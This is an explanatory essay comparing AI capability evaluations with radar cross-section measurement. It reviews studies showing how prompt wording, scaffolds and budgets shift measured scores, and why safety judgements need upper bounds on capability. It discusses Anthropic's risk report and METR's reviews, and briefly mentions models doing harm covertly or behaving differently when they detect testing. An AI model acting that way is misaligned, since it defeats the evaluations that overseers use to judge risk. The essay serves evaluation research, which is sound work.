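# Does a model's measured capability depend on how it is tested, as a radar echo depends on viewing angle?

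## What do radar engineers measure, and what is the counterpart in AI testing?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, and record the share it solves. That share depends both on the model and on how the evaluators word the instructions, which software tools they supply and how long they let the model work. A model that fails under one set of choices may succeed under another. Companies and governments use these tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, so it matters how much a different test setup would have changed the result.

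Radar engineers have worked with measurements that depend on viewing angle since the 1940s. An aircraft's echo can be a thousand times weaker in one direction than in another, and a small change in the radar's frequency can bring back an echo that had vanished. Engineers therefore measure a target from many directions, often at several frequencies, and have worked out what they can conclude from a given number of measurements. Whether their reasoning applies to AI models depends partly on what an echo is and why it varies.

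### Radar cross-section

A radar sends out a radio wave and picks up whatever part of it the target scatters back. Engineers express the strength of that echo as the target's radar cross-section, written σ: the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo as the target, for a given angle, frequency and polarisation (the orientation of the wave's electric field). Eugene Knott, who wrote the chapter on the subject in Skolnik's *Radar Handbook* (1990), uses a metal sphere as the ideal reflector, because a sphere looks the same from every side. His formal definition is

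σ = lim (R → ∞) 4πR² · |E_s|² / |E_0|²

where E_0 is the strength of the electric field arriving at the target, E_s is the strength of the scattered field back at the radar, and R is the distance between them. Far from the target the scattered field weakens in proportion to R, so the factor R² cancels the effect of distance and leaves a property of the target, in square metres.

The cross-section can differ greatly from the target's physical size. A large metal sphere with a projected area of one square metre has a cross-section of about 1 m². A flat metal plate of the same area, directly facing a radar with a wavelength λ of 3 cm, has a cross-section of 4πA²/λ², or about 14,000 m². If the plate is square, tilting it by three degrees reduces its echo more than a hundredfold, because it then reflects most of the energy away from the radar.

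Engineers state such ratios in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of ten, 20 dB a factor of a hundred and 30 dB a factor of a thousand. An aircraft can have a cross-section 30 dB larger when seen from the side than when seen nose-on, according to *Radar Cross-sections*, an online overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. A full description of a target therefore requires a table of values over angle, frequency and polarisation.

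### Two reflectors

Much of the variation comes from interference. An aircraft or ship acts like a collection of separate reflecting points, and the radar receives the sum of their echoes. Each echo is a wave whose phase depends on the distance it has travelled. Echoes reinforce each other when they arrive in step and cancel when they arrive half a cycle out of step.

The smallest example has two identical reflectors, each with cross-section σ₀, a distance D apart. Sjöberg (2019), in *Target fluctuation models*, a university lecture, derives its echo in a few lines. Let θ be the angle between the radar's line of sight and the perpendicular to the line that joins the reflectors. At θ = 0 both are equally far from the radar. At any other angle one of them is nearer by D·sin θ, and since the wave travels out and back, the two paths differ by 2D·sin θ. Every wavelength of path difference adds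 2π to the phase, so the two echoes differ in phase by

φ = 4πD·sin θ / λ

Each echo has amplitude √σ₀. Measured from the midpoint between the reflectors, one echo is ahead by φ/2 and the other behind by φ/2, and their sum is

√σ₀·e^(jφ/2) + √σ₀·e^(−jφ/2) = 2√σ₀·cos(φ/2)

The cross-section is the square of this amplitude:

σ = 4σ₀·cos²(2πD·sin θ / λ)

The echo varies between zero and 4σ₀, where σ₀ is the echo from a single reflector. On average it is 2σ₀, which is what the two reflectors would give if their echoes did not interfere.

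The echo's strength changes rapidly with viewing angle. For D = 10 m, about the length of a small aircraft, and λ = 3 cm (a frequency of 10 GHz), the first null, where the echo vanishes, comes when 2πD·sin θ/λ = π/2. This gives sin θ = λ/4D = 0.00075, or θ of about 0.043°, so rotating the same target by less than a twentieth of a degree takes the echo from its maximum to zero. Further nulls follow at intervals of λ/2D in sin θ, about 0.086° near broadside, and a quarter turn of the target passes through 667 nulls. Their spacing determines how finely an engineer has to sample the angle.

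### Many reflectors, and what one look is worth

For a real aircraft nobody can use this sum directly, since it would require the position of every reflecting point to within a fraction of the wavelength. Engineers treat the phases as random instead. With many reflectors of similar strength, the total echo is a sum of many small contributions with random phases, and its power follows an exponential distribution:

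p(σ) = (1/σ̄)·e^(−σ/σ̄)

where σ̄ is the mean cross-section. Sjöberg points out that the randomness is a convenience. Once the reflectors are in place the echo at each angle is fully determined, and the probability describes an engineer who does not know the angle exactly.

Under this distribution, the chance that a single look falls below a fraction x of the mean is 1 − e^(−x). About 63% of looks fall below the mean, because a minority of strong echoes pulls it up. About 9.5% fall below a tenth of the mean, so an engineer who looked only once would have about that chance of underestimating the target at least tenfold. Averaging independent looks quickly reduces this chance, to about 1.8% with two looks and about 0.02% with five.

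In an example of Sjöberg's, a 10 m aircraft flying across the radar's line of sight at 200 m/s, 30 km away, takes 225 milliseconds to turn far enough for its echo to change substantially. A hundred pulses sent in a tenth of that time therefore amount, in effect, to one independent measurement.

Peter Swerling, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, built this distinction into the theory of detection. Swerling (1954), in *Probability of Detection for Fluctuating Targets*, calculated how likely a search radar is to detect a target under several models of how the echo fluctuates, and engineers still use four cases that bear his name. Cases 1 and 2 assume the exponential distribution. In case 1 every pulse within one sweep of the antenna returns the same echo, while in case 2 each pulse is a fresh draw. Cases 3 and 4 repeat the pair for a target with one dominant reflector among many small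 ones, for which engineers use the density

p(σ) = (4σ/σ̄²)·e^(−2σ/σ̄)

This is also the distribution of the average of two independent, exponentially distributed looks, so a single look at such a target falls below a tenth of the mean only 1.8% of the time. How well one look estimates the mean depends on how the target is built.

### Changing the frequency

When a target turns too slowly for its echo to change much between measurements, an engineer can change the radar's frequency instead. The phases depend on both wavelength and angle, so a new wavelength shifts them as a rotation would. Engineers call this frequency diversity, or frequency agility when the radar changes frequency from pulse to pulse. Nathanson and Reilly surveyed its benefits in 1970 in the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

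For two equal reflectors, they give the frequency shift that fills in a deep null as 37.5 MHz divided by the distance in metres between the reflectors along the line of sight. If the 10 m pair points straight at the radar, the shift is 3.75 MHz, less than 0.05% of a 10 GHz carrier. If the pair is exactly broadside, the two paths are equal at every frequency, so shifting the frequency has no effect. Changing the frequency therefore gives a new look only when the target has some depth along the line of sight.

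Nathanson and Reilly's main measured example is a roughly spherical satellite, 54 inches (1.4 m) across, with stub antennas. Near 10 GHz, at an aspect angle of 85.7°, it had a deep null only 40 MHz wide. Averaging the echoes at eight frequencies spread over 250 MHz raised the deepest nulls, those more than 25 dB below one square metre, by 17 dB (a factor of fifty). Shallower nulls, between 15 and 25 dB below one square metre, rose by 10 dB on average. A modest shift in frequency changed the echo considerably in a sector where the mean cross-section was only 0.5 m², but changed it little in a sector where the mean was 21 m². They remark that no change in frequency is needed where the echo is strong at every frequency.

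For another target, a conical missile 150 inches (3.8 m) long, using sixteen frequencies over 250 MHz greatly reduced the chance of a very weak echo, and doubling the spread helped only slightly more. Nathanson and Reilly explain that the first few independent samples bring most of the gain. The gain also depends on how many misses the operator can accept. In one set of aircraft trials, hopping over about thirty frequencies improved sensitivity by 6.4 dB for an operator who wanted to detect the target 95% of the time, but by only 1.6 dB for one content with 50%.

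All of these results concern the avoidance of very weak echoes. They do not show that a few looks will find the strongest one.

### How evaluators test an AI model

Most models that evaluators test for dangerous abilities are language models, which take in text and continue it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The evaluator supplies a text called the prompt, which contains the task and usually some instructions, such as to reason step by step or to give the answer in a particular form.

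For each next token, the model computes a score z_i for every candidate i, and the software picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(z_i/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidates' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely as the other at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. Near T = 0, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring candidate. At ordinary temperatures, a model can therefore solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed.

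Two further settings control how much work the model does. Reasoning effort, which is adjustable in many current models, affects how much intermediate text the model writes before it answers. The token budget is the total number of tokens the evaluator allows for a task, which limits how often the model can check its work and start again.

For longer tasks, evaluators also need a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, manages its memory and decides when to call it again. Without a scaffold, the model can only reply with text.

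A test might consist of 100 faulty programs, with hidden checks that determine whether a repair works. One evaluator pastes each program into a prompt, asks for a corrected version and grades the first reply. Another uses a scaffold in which the model can run the program, read the error messages and try again until it has used two million tokens. Both could report "the model's score", but the two numbers might be far apart because the evaluators tested the model under different configurations. A configuration is one full choice of prompt wording, scaffold, tools, sampling settings (such as temperature) and budget. The measured score is the share of tasks that the model solves under one configuration.

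A capability is what a model can do under at least one configuration that the people concerned could find. Success on a test is good evidence of capability if the task is hard to solve by luck or cheating. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, since the instructions may have been unclear or the budget too small. Evaluators call the search for better configurations elicitation, and the term also covers light further training that brings out what a model can already do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the best score that could be reached, and a single test is not enough to determine its size.

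S(c) is the measured score under configuration c. The typical score is the average of S(c) over a stated distribution of configurations, such as the prompts that ordinary users write. The best score is the largest S(c) over a stated set of configurations. Each figure means little unless its distribution or set is stated, because a different distribution can give a different average, and enlarging the set can raise the maximum but not lower it.

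The comparison with radar then looks like this.

| Radar | AI testing |
|---|---|
| Target | Model |
| Aspect angle | Prompt |
| Frequency | Scaffold or budget |
| Echo at one angle and frequency | Measured score under one configuration |
| Noise in the receiver | Differences between repeated runs due to random sampling |
| Mean or median over a sector | Typical score |
| Highest peak over a sector | Best score |

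The analogy is closer in some rows than in others. Angle and frequency are numbers, so an engineer can say that two angles are close, but prompts have no such scale. The interference formula predicts the echo of a known target exactly, while evaluators have no comparable way to predict a score from a prompt. An aircraft keeps its shape when a radar points at it, whereas a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently.

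### The average and the peak

In the published measurements that Knott reproduces in Skolnik's handbook, radar engineers mostly summarise a target by its middle values. For a C-54 transport aircraft, the curves show averages over cells ten degrees wide in each direction. For a large naval auxiliary ship, which steamed in a circle on Chesapeake Bay while a radar on shore recorded it, they show the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles within windows of two degrees. There is also a rule of thumb for warships,

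σ = 52·f^(1/2)·D^(3/2)

with σ in square metres, f the radar frequency in megahertz and D here the ship's displacement in kilotons. It rests on median values for ships of 2 to 17 kilotons seen from the bow and quarter directions, and it deliberately leaves out the strong peaks at broadside.

This makes sense for a radar operator, who wants to know at what range the equipment will usually detect a ship and isn't harmed by an unusually strong echo. But for a stealth aircraft, a single strong echo toward an enemy radar may reveal the aircraft, so designers work to reduce the cross-section at the angles that matter most in combat, as IEEE describes.

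People who test AI models differ in the same way. A company that wants a model to answer customers' letters cares about the average score over the prompts its staff will write. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network cares about the best score, because an attacker can try many prompts and scaffolds and needs only one that works. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks under nine configurations and 60% under a tenth. An evaluator who reports only the average, 10.5%, will understate what an attacker could achieve. An evaluator who tests only three of the ten configurations, chosen at random, has a 70% chance of missing the one that scores 60%.

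The average and the peak also respond differently to more testing. Under the exponential model for radar echoes, the average of n independent looks settles toward the mean, σ̄, as n grows. The highest of n looks has an expected value of σ̄·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is 2.3 times the mean for five looks and 5.2 times the mean for a hundred. Five looks very rarely give a gross underestimate of the average, but they leave the highest peak largely unknown. An AI test score can only climb to 100%, but until it reaches that limit, a few tests likewise leave the evaluator unsure of the highest score the model can get.

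### Why an upper bound matters

A recent safety judgement shows how much can depend on a model's best score. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, periodically assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other things, misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The first of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being caught. Anthropic lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

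In October, METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that they also questioned the report's methodology.

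Anthropic's opening claim, that the model could not do great harm even if it tried, needs an upper bound on capability. The later claims are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Since the model might still have bad aims and the safeguards might fail, the opening claim has to hold without them. A modest measured score supports it only if no other configuration within reach would have produced a much higher score. Even a precise estimate of the typical score does not show this.

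Such bounds are hard to get. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. But METR concluded that the tasks could not bound the model's capabilities and that it would need more hard tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on its own tests, the trend across earlier models and information from Anthropic.

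The test in that case had too few hard tasks. The radar counterpart is an echo that overloads the receiver, a problem that measuring from more angles does not fix. Similarly, a better prompt could only have pushed the score closer to the maximum. Anthropic's own measurements have the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research had saturated by August, meaning that the models were scoring near the top. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much wider access to Anthropic's unpublished data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

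When a test has more hard tasks than the model can solve, the score stays below the maximum, and the uncertainty comes from the configurations that nobody tried. The easiest part of a configuration to vary is the wording of the prompt.

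## How much does a score change with the wording of the prompt?

Early measurements found that prompts with the same meaning could produce very different scores. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout: capital letters, spaces, line breaks and the punctuation between a label such as "Answer" and the text after it. For each of 53 tasks, they compared the best and worst scores among ten randomly chosen layouts. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, across 320 layouts, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, changed single words. Another Meta model, OPT 30b, classified film reviews with 82% accuracy when the questions used "may"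 and 66% when they used "might".

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, ran 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions, collecting about 6.5 million answers. Rewording the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. On one task, the 11-billion-parameter model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. All these models are now old, and some of the spread may have come from scoring methods that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, a problem that Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) documented in *Flaw or Artifact?*.

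### One question, many wordings

These experiments changed a template that all the questions in a task share. In October 2026, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, reworded each question separately. Their basic quantity is the accessibility of a question q, the probability that a model succeeds on a randomly chosen equivalent wording of it:

A_q = Pr(success on a random wording of q)

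"What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are two wordings of one question. If a model answers six of eight such wordings correctly while the instructions, tools, sampling settings and scoring stay fixed, its estimated accessibility for that question is 0.75.

A benchmark with hundreds of questions gives hundreds of these values, which Faghih and colleagues call the model's accessibility profile. They summarise it in several ways:

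- Mean accessibility, μ = E[A_q], is the average over questions. It is the typical score, with equivalent wordings as the stated distribution of configurations.
- The latent share, P(A_q > 0), is the share of questions the model answers correctly under at least one wording.
- The reliable share, P(A_q = 1), is the share it answers correctly under every wording.
- Access@k = E[1 − (1 − A_q)^k] is the probability that at least one of k random wordings succeeds.
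- Reliable@k = E[A_q^k] is the probability that all k succeed.

At k = 1, Access@k and Reliable@k both equal the mean. As k grows, Access@k rises toward the latent share and Reliable@k falls toward the reliable share. Access@k is related to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Evaluators usually compute pass@k by sampling the same prompt k times.

The relevant figure depends on how serious a failure would be. Access@k matters to an attacker who can keep retrying, while a company that feeds a model's answers unchecked into another program needs Reliable@k.

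Two imaginary models on a test of 100 questions show how far the figures can diverge.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved under every wording | 60 | 40 |
| Questions solved under half the wordings | 0 | 40 |
| Questions never solved | 40 | 20 |
| Mean accessibility | 60% | 60% |
| Access@5 | 60% | 78.75% |
| Reliable@5 | 60% | 41.25% |

On a question with accessibility 0.5, five wordings have a 1/32 chance of all failing and the same chance of all succeeding. Model B's 40 uncertain questions therefore add 38.75 points to its Access@5, which requires at least one wording to succeed, but only 1.25 to its Reliable@5, which requires all five. The models would probably get similar scores on an ordinary benchmark, but B is much better for a user who can retry and much worse for one who can't.

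Faghih and colleagues prove a general version. Let R(τ) be the share of questions with accessibility of at least τ, for τ between 0 and 1. The area under this curve is the mean accessibility. Model A's curve is flat at 60%, while model B's is at 80% up to τ = 0.5 and at 40% beyond it, so both have a mean of 60%. Whenever two models have the same mean and their curves cross exactly once, the model whose curve is higher to the right of the crossing does at least as well on Reliable@k for every k, and the other model does at least as well on Access@k. Reliable@k averages A^k over the questions, where A is a question's accessibility. A^k bends upward as A increases, so for a fixed mean accessibility the average is highest when every question's accessibility is 0 or 1. Access@k averages 1 − (1 − A)^k, which bends downward, so its average is higher when accessibilities are in the middle.

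### How many outcomes depend on the wording

Faghih and colleagues applied this to real models using six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models tested on each. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions by restructuring sentences or changing their tone. The researchers discarded any rewording that shared more than 80% of its words with the original. Two other language models then judged whether each remaining rewording asked the same thing as the original, and a third checked that the two logically implied each other. Human annotators examined 1,072 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 97 to 98% of them. Each remaining question had at least five wordings, with a median of seven to ten depending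 on the benchmark. The tested models answered at temperature zero.

The table gives medians over the models. Each column has its own median, so the columns do not subtract exactly.

| Benchmark | Score on original wording | Reliable share | Latent share | Outcome depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
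| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |

On TruthfulQA, whether the median model answered correctly depended on the wording for more than half the questions. The figure for SimpleQA is low because, for most of its questions, no model answered correctly under any wording. Testing more wordings could raise the numbers in the last column but not lower them, since a question that a model has answered both correctly and incorrectly stays in that group.

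The latent share can overstate what a model could do, because it counts lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guessed afresh at each of seven wordings would be right at least once 87% of the time, which matches the latent share in the MMLU row. Lucky guesses are much rarer on GSM8K, where the answer is a number. The median model failed few GSM8K questions in their original form, but it solved 64% of those under at least one other wording and 28% under most of the wordings. A failure on one wording is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model cannot solve the problem. Successes were more consistent, as the model failed under at least one other wording on 18% of the questions it had solved in their original form.

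Despite these changes, the average score moves little. In July, the same group tested 13 models on four of these benchmarks for an earlier paper, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Averaging over wordings usually moved a score by less than five points from its value on the original wording, and by 7.3 at most. But up to 23% of questions received a different grade when the researchers replaced the answer to the original wording with the most common result across wordings. For Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, 23% of grades on TruthfulQA changed, but the overall score stayed the same because gains and losses cancelled out.

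Wording effects should cancel this way when each question has its own wording. Suppose every question in a set of 500 had an accessibility of 0.5, the value that gives the largest variance. Choosing one wording at random for each question would give a score with a standard deviation of √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A shared template can push every answer in the same direction, so the effects add up instead of canceling. This is probably one reason Sclar and colleagues saw much larger gaps.

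Rewording can also shift scores consistently in one direction. On GSM8K, all 13 models in the July study scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across wordings than on the original. The original questions may have been in the models' training data, or some of the new wordings may have been a little harder to follow.

Averages also hide trade-offs like the one between models A and B. Across the five benchmarks other than SimpleQA, the October study has 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility differs by two points or less. In 53% of these pairs, the model with the higher Access@5 had the lower Reliable@5. Part of this is arithmetic. For a question with accessibility p, 1 − (1 − p)² + p² = 2p, so Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the mean. If two models have exactly equal means, the one with the higher Access@2 must therefore have the lower Reliable@2, unless they tie on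 both. Many pairs with nearly equal means will also reverse order at k = 5, even if the gaps are tiny. In 11 of the 118 pairs, the order reversed and both gaps exceeded two points. The largest reversal was between two Meta models on MMLU whose means were within 0.1 points of each other. LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of LLaMA-3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

### New wordings and repeated samples

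An evaluator also needs to know whether rewording a prompt adds anything that resampling the same prompt would not. Faghih and colleagues tested this with four models (GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B) on about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. They wrote each question in seven wordings and had each model answer every wording five times, all at a temperature of 0.7, so that they could compare five answers to one wording with one answer to each of five wordings.

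In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording the prompt changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating the same prompt did. On TruthfulQA, two answers by Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it answered only about 1% of questions correctly.

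Trying five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. It lowered the chance that all five attempts succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

When wordings differ in success rate, changing the wording for each attempt raises the chance of at least one success and lowers the chance that every attempt succeeds. This follows from probability theory, so the experiment was needed only to measure the size of the two effects. Suppose half the wordings of a question succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%. If an evaluator picks one wording at random and samples it five times, the chance of at least one success is only 70%, because a poor wording lowers the odds on all five attempts. The chance that all five succeed is 30%. With a new randomly chosen wording each time, those chances become 97% and 3%.

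The two rates of disagreement also show how much of the variation comes from wording and how much from random sampling. If p is the probability of success under one particular wording, two answers to the same wording disagree with probability 2E[p(1 − p)]. Two answers to independently chosen wordings disagree with probability 2E[p(1 − p)] + 2Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of p across wordings. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the extra term is 17.2 − 6.6 = 10.6 percentage points. Wording therefore accounts for about 62% (10.6/17.2) of the variation in the model's success on a given question, and random sampling for the other 38%.

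This experiment is the closest AI testing comes to moving the radar rather than sending another pulse from the same place. Repeated samples of one prompt are less redundant than Sjöberg's hundred pulses, at least at a temperature of 0.7, but they still miss much of the variation. They miss more at temperature zero, where repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in at most 4.9% of cases, because of small irregularities in the computation, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4%. An evaluator who computes pass@k from a single prompt will therefore tend to underestimate what the model can achieve in k attempts and overestimate how reliably it works for people who word their requests differently.

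### Are the strongest models less sensitive?

The models in the October study were mostly small, with downloadable weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The rest were OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4-Mini. The study included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages in the table may not hold for them.

Larger models in these families were less sensitive to wording, but the size of the improvement depended on the test. On GSM8K, moving to the next larger model in a family cut the share of questions whose outcome depended on wording from 28% to 17% on average. On TruthfulQA, the same step cut it only from 56% to 54%. Switching on extended reasoning in six Qwen3 models raised the reliable share by about 8 points on GSM8K but lowered it by 10.9 on MMLU. Among still smaller models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*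 (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found no reliable relation between size and the gap in scores between the best and worst prompts. On a film-review classification test, that gap was 8 points for a 3.8-billion-parameter model and 50 points for a 7.2-billion-parameter one.

The unevenness probably arises because wording matters most for questions at the edge of a model's ability. The variance of a single outcome, A_q(1 − A_q), is greatest at an accessibility of 0.5 and is zero at 0 and 1. A strong model on an easy test has few questions near 0.5, so its score looks steady, but it may look erratic again on a harder test. Consistent with this, Faghih and colleagues found in their July paper that the gap between the original score and the latent share was widest among models of middling performance.

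*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, provides the most direct comparison of leading and smaller models. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change to the prompt, the table gives the largest drop from the score on the clean prompt, averaged over the benchmarks, in percentage points.

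| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 to 1.2 |
| Stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around it | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 to 21.6 |
| Typos, split words and similar damage | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 to 9.4 |

The two leading models had largely overcome the sensitivity to layout that made the early results striking, but they were about as vulnerable to typos as models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5's score fell unusually far when the prompts were paraphrased, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 still lost an average of 2.4 points to the most damaging word-level changes, compared with 2.8 without it.

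Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in whether answers were correct into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to the prompt. The prompt's part, the average of A_q(1 − A_q), was more than a quarter of the total for the two commercial models and roughly half for most of the others. Because each model answered each prompt only once, these shares include some variation from random sampling and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

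Results on logic puzzles are more encouraging. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 350 groups of equivalent problems, with changes such as turning "if A then B" into "if not B then not A". GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3% on overall consistency, and the full GPT-5.4 scored 86.6%. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model built for reasoning, scored 96.9%. The measure counts only groups whose answers are both correct and consistent, so part of the improvement comes from better logic.

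All of these tests grade a model's reply to a question. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps with tools. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on tasks from GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling problems, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service with 26 usable tasks. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, then divided the score on the paraphrases by the score on the original, capping the result at 1. The newest models generally did modestly better on this measure, but the differences between models remained large. Most of the agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data, so rewording the task separated the models more than these changes did.

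That ratio probably understates the effect on individual tasks. It compares two averages, so a task the model solves only under a new wording offsets one it solves only under the old, as with Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. With 26 tasks, each one accounts for almost four points of the score. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and they note that a different scaffold could give qualitatively different results.

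## How much does a score change with the scaffold, the tools and the budget?

Changing the scaffold can move a leading model's score by 28 percentage points, as Starace found in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). The experiment used 139 GAIA questions, 53 from the easiest of the benchmark's three levels and 86 from Level 2. Five models attempted each question three times under each of three scaffolds:

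- ReAct is the standard loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool until it has an answer.
- In planner-actor-rater, the model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- In planner-then-executor, the model first writes a plan without using any tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

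The table shows the share of Level 2 questions each model answered correctly, and the gap in points between its best and worst scaffold at both levels. The gaps come from unrounded scores. The figures exclude the Claude runs that a software fault cut short.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 3 |
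| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

Starace registered four predictions before collecting the data. One was that the choice of scaffold would change at least one model's Level 1 score by ten points or more, and Haiku's changed by 25. Another was that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The three Claude models fit that prediction at Level 1, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. They did not fit it at Level 2, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap in the study. A regression over all the results confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models, but not in the predicted direction. Not all strong models were sensitive, though, as GPT-5.5's score changed little at either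 level.

Starace also expected planner-actor-rater to beat ReAct on the harder questions. It led by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, but its leads for Gemini (6 points) and GPT-5.5 (2 points) were too small to distinguish from chance. The last prediction, that planning ahead would help with questions that involve reading files, failed, but only 16 questions came with documents.

The scaffolds behind the 28-point gap did not all have the same tools. ReAct gave the model a web browser to operate itself, while planner-then-executor and planner-actor-rater gave it a search tool and a text editor. Opus's scores with these two scaffolds differ by only about one point, so the 28-point gap could come from the tools, from having a planning step, or from both. For some other models, the scaffold's structure clearly mattered even with the same tools. Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater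 than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 11 points lower.

The better scores did not come from more tool calls or more text. At Level 2, ReAct produced the most text and averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Gemini with planner-then-executor had the highest Level 2 score in the table and the lowest cost, about $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with planner-actor-rater cost about $1.20 per correct answer, partly because the software fault wasted some runs.

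Starace worked alone and used one benchmark, and the answers to the questions tested are public. The registered plan called for extended reasoning, but Starace switched it off after pilot runs showed that its cost was hard to predict. A model that reasons at length before acting may do much of a separate planner's work itself, so the gaps could be smaller at the settings people normally use.

### Why other studies found different effects

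*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, solved about 33% of the software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best scaffold on the public leaderboard. The simple scaffold offered a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages or two million tokens. The leading public scaffolds usually allowed more computation and used prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests.

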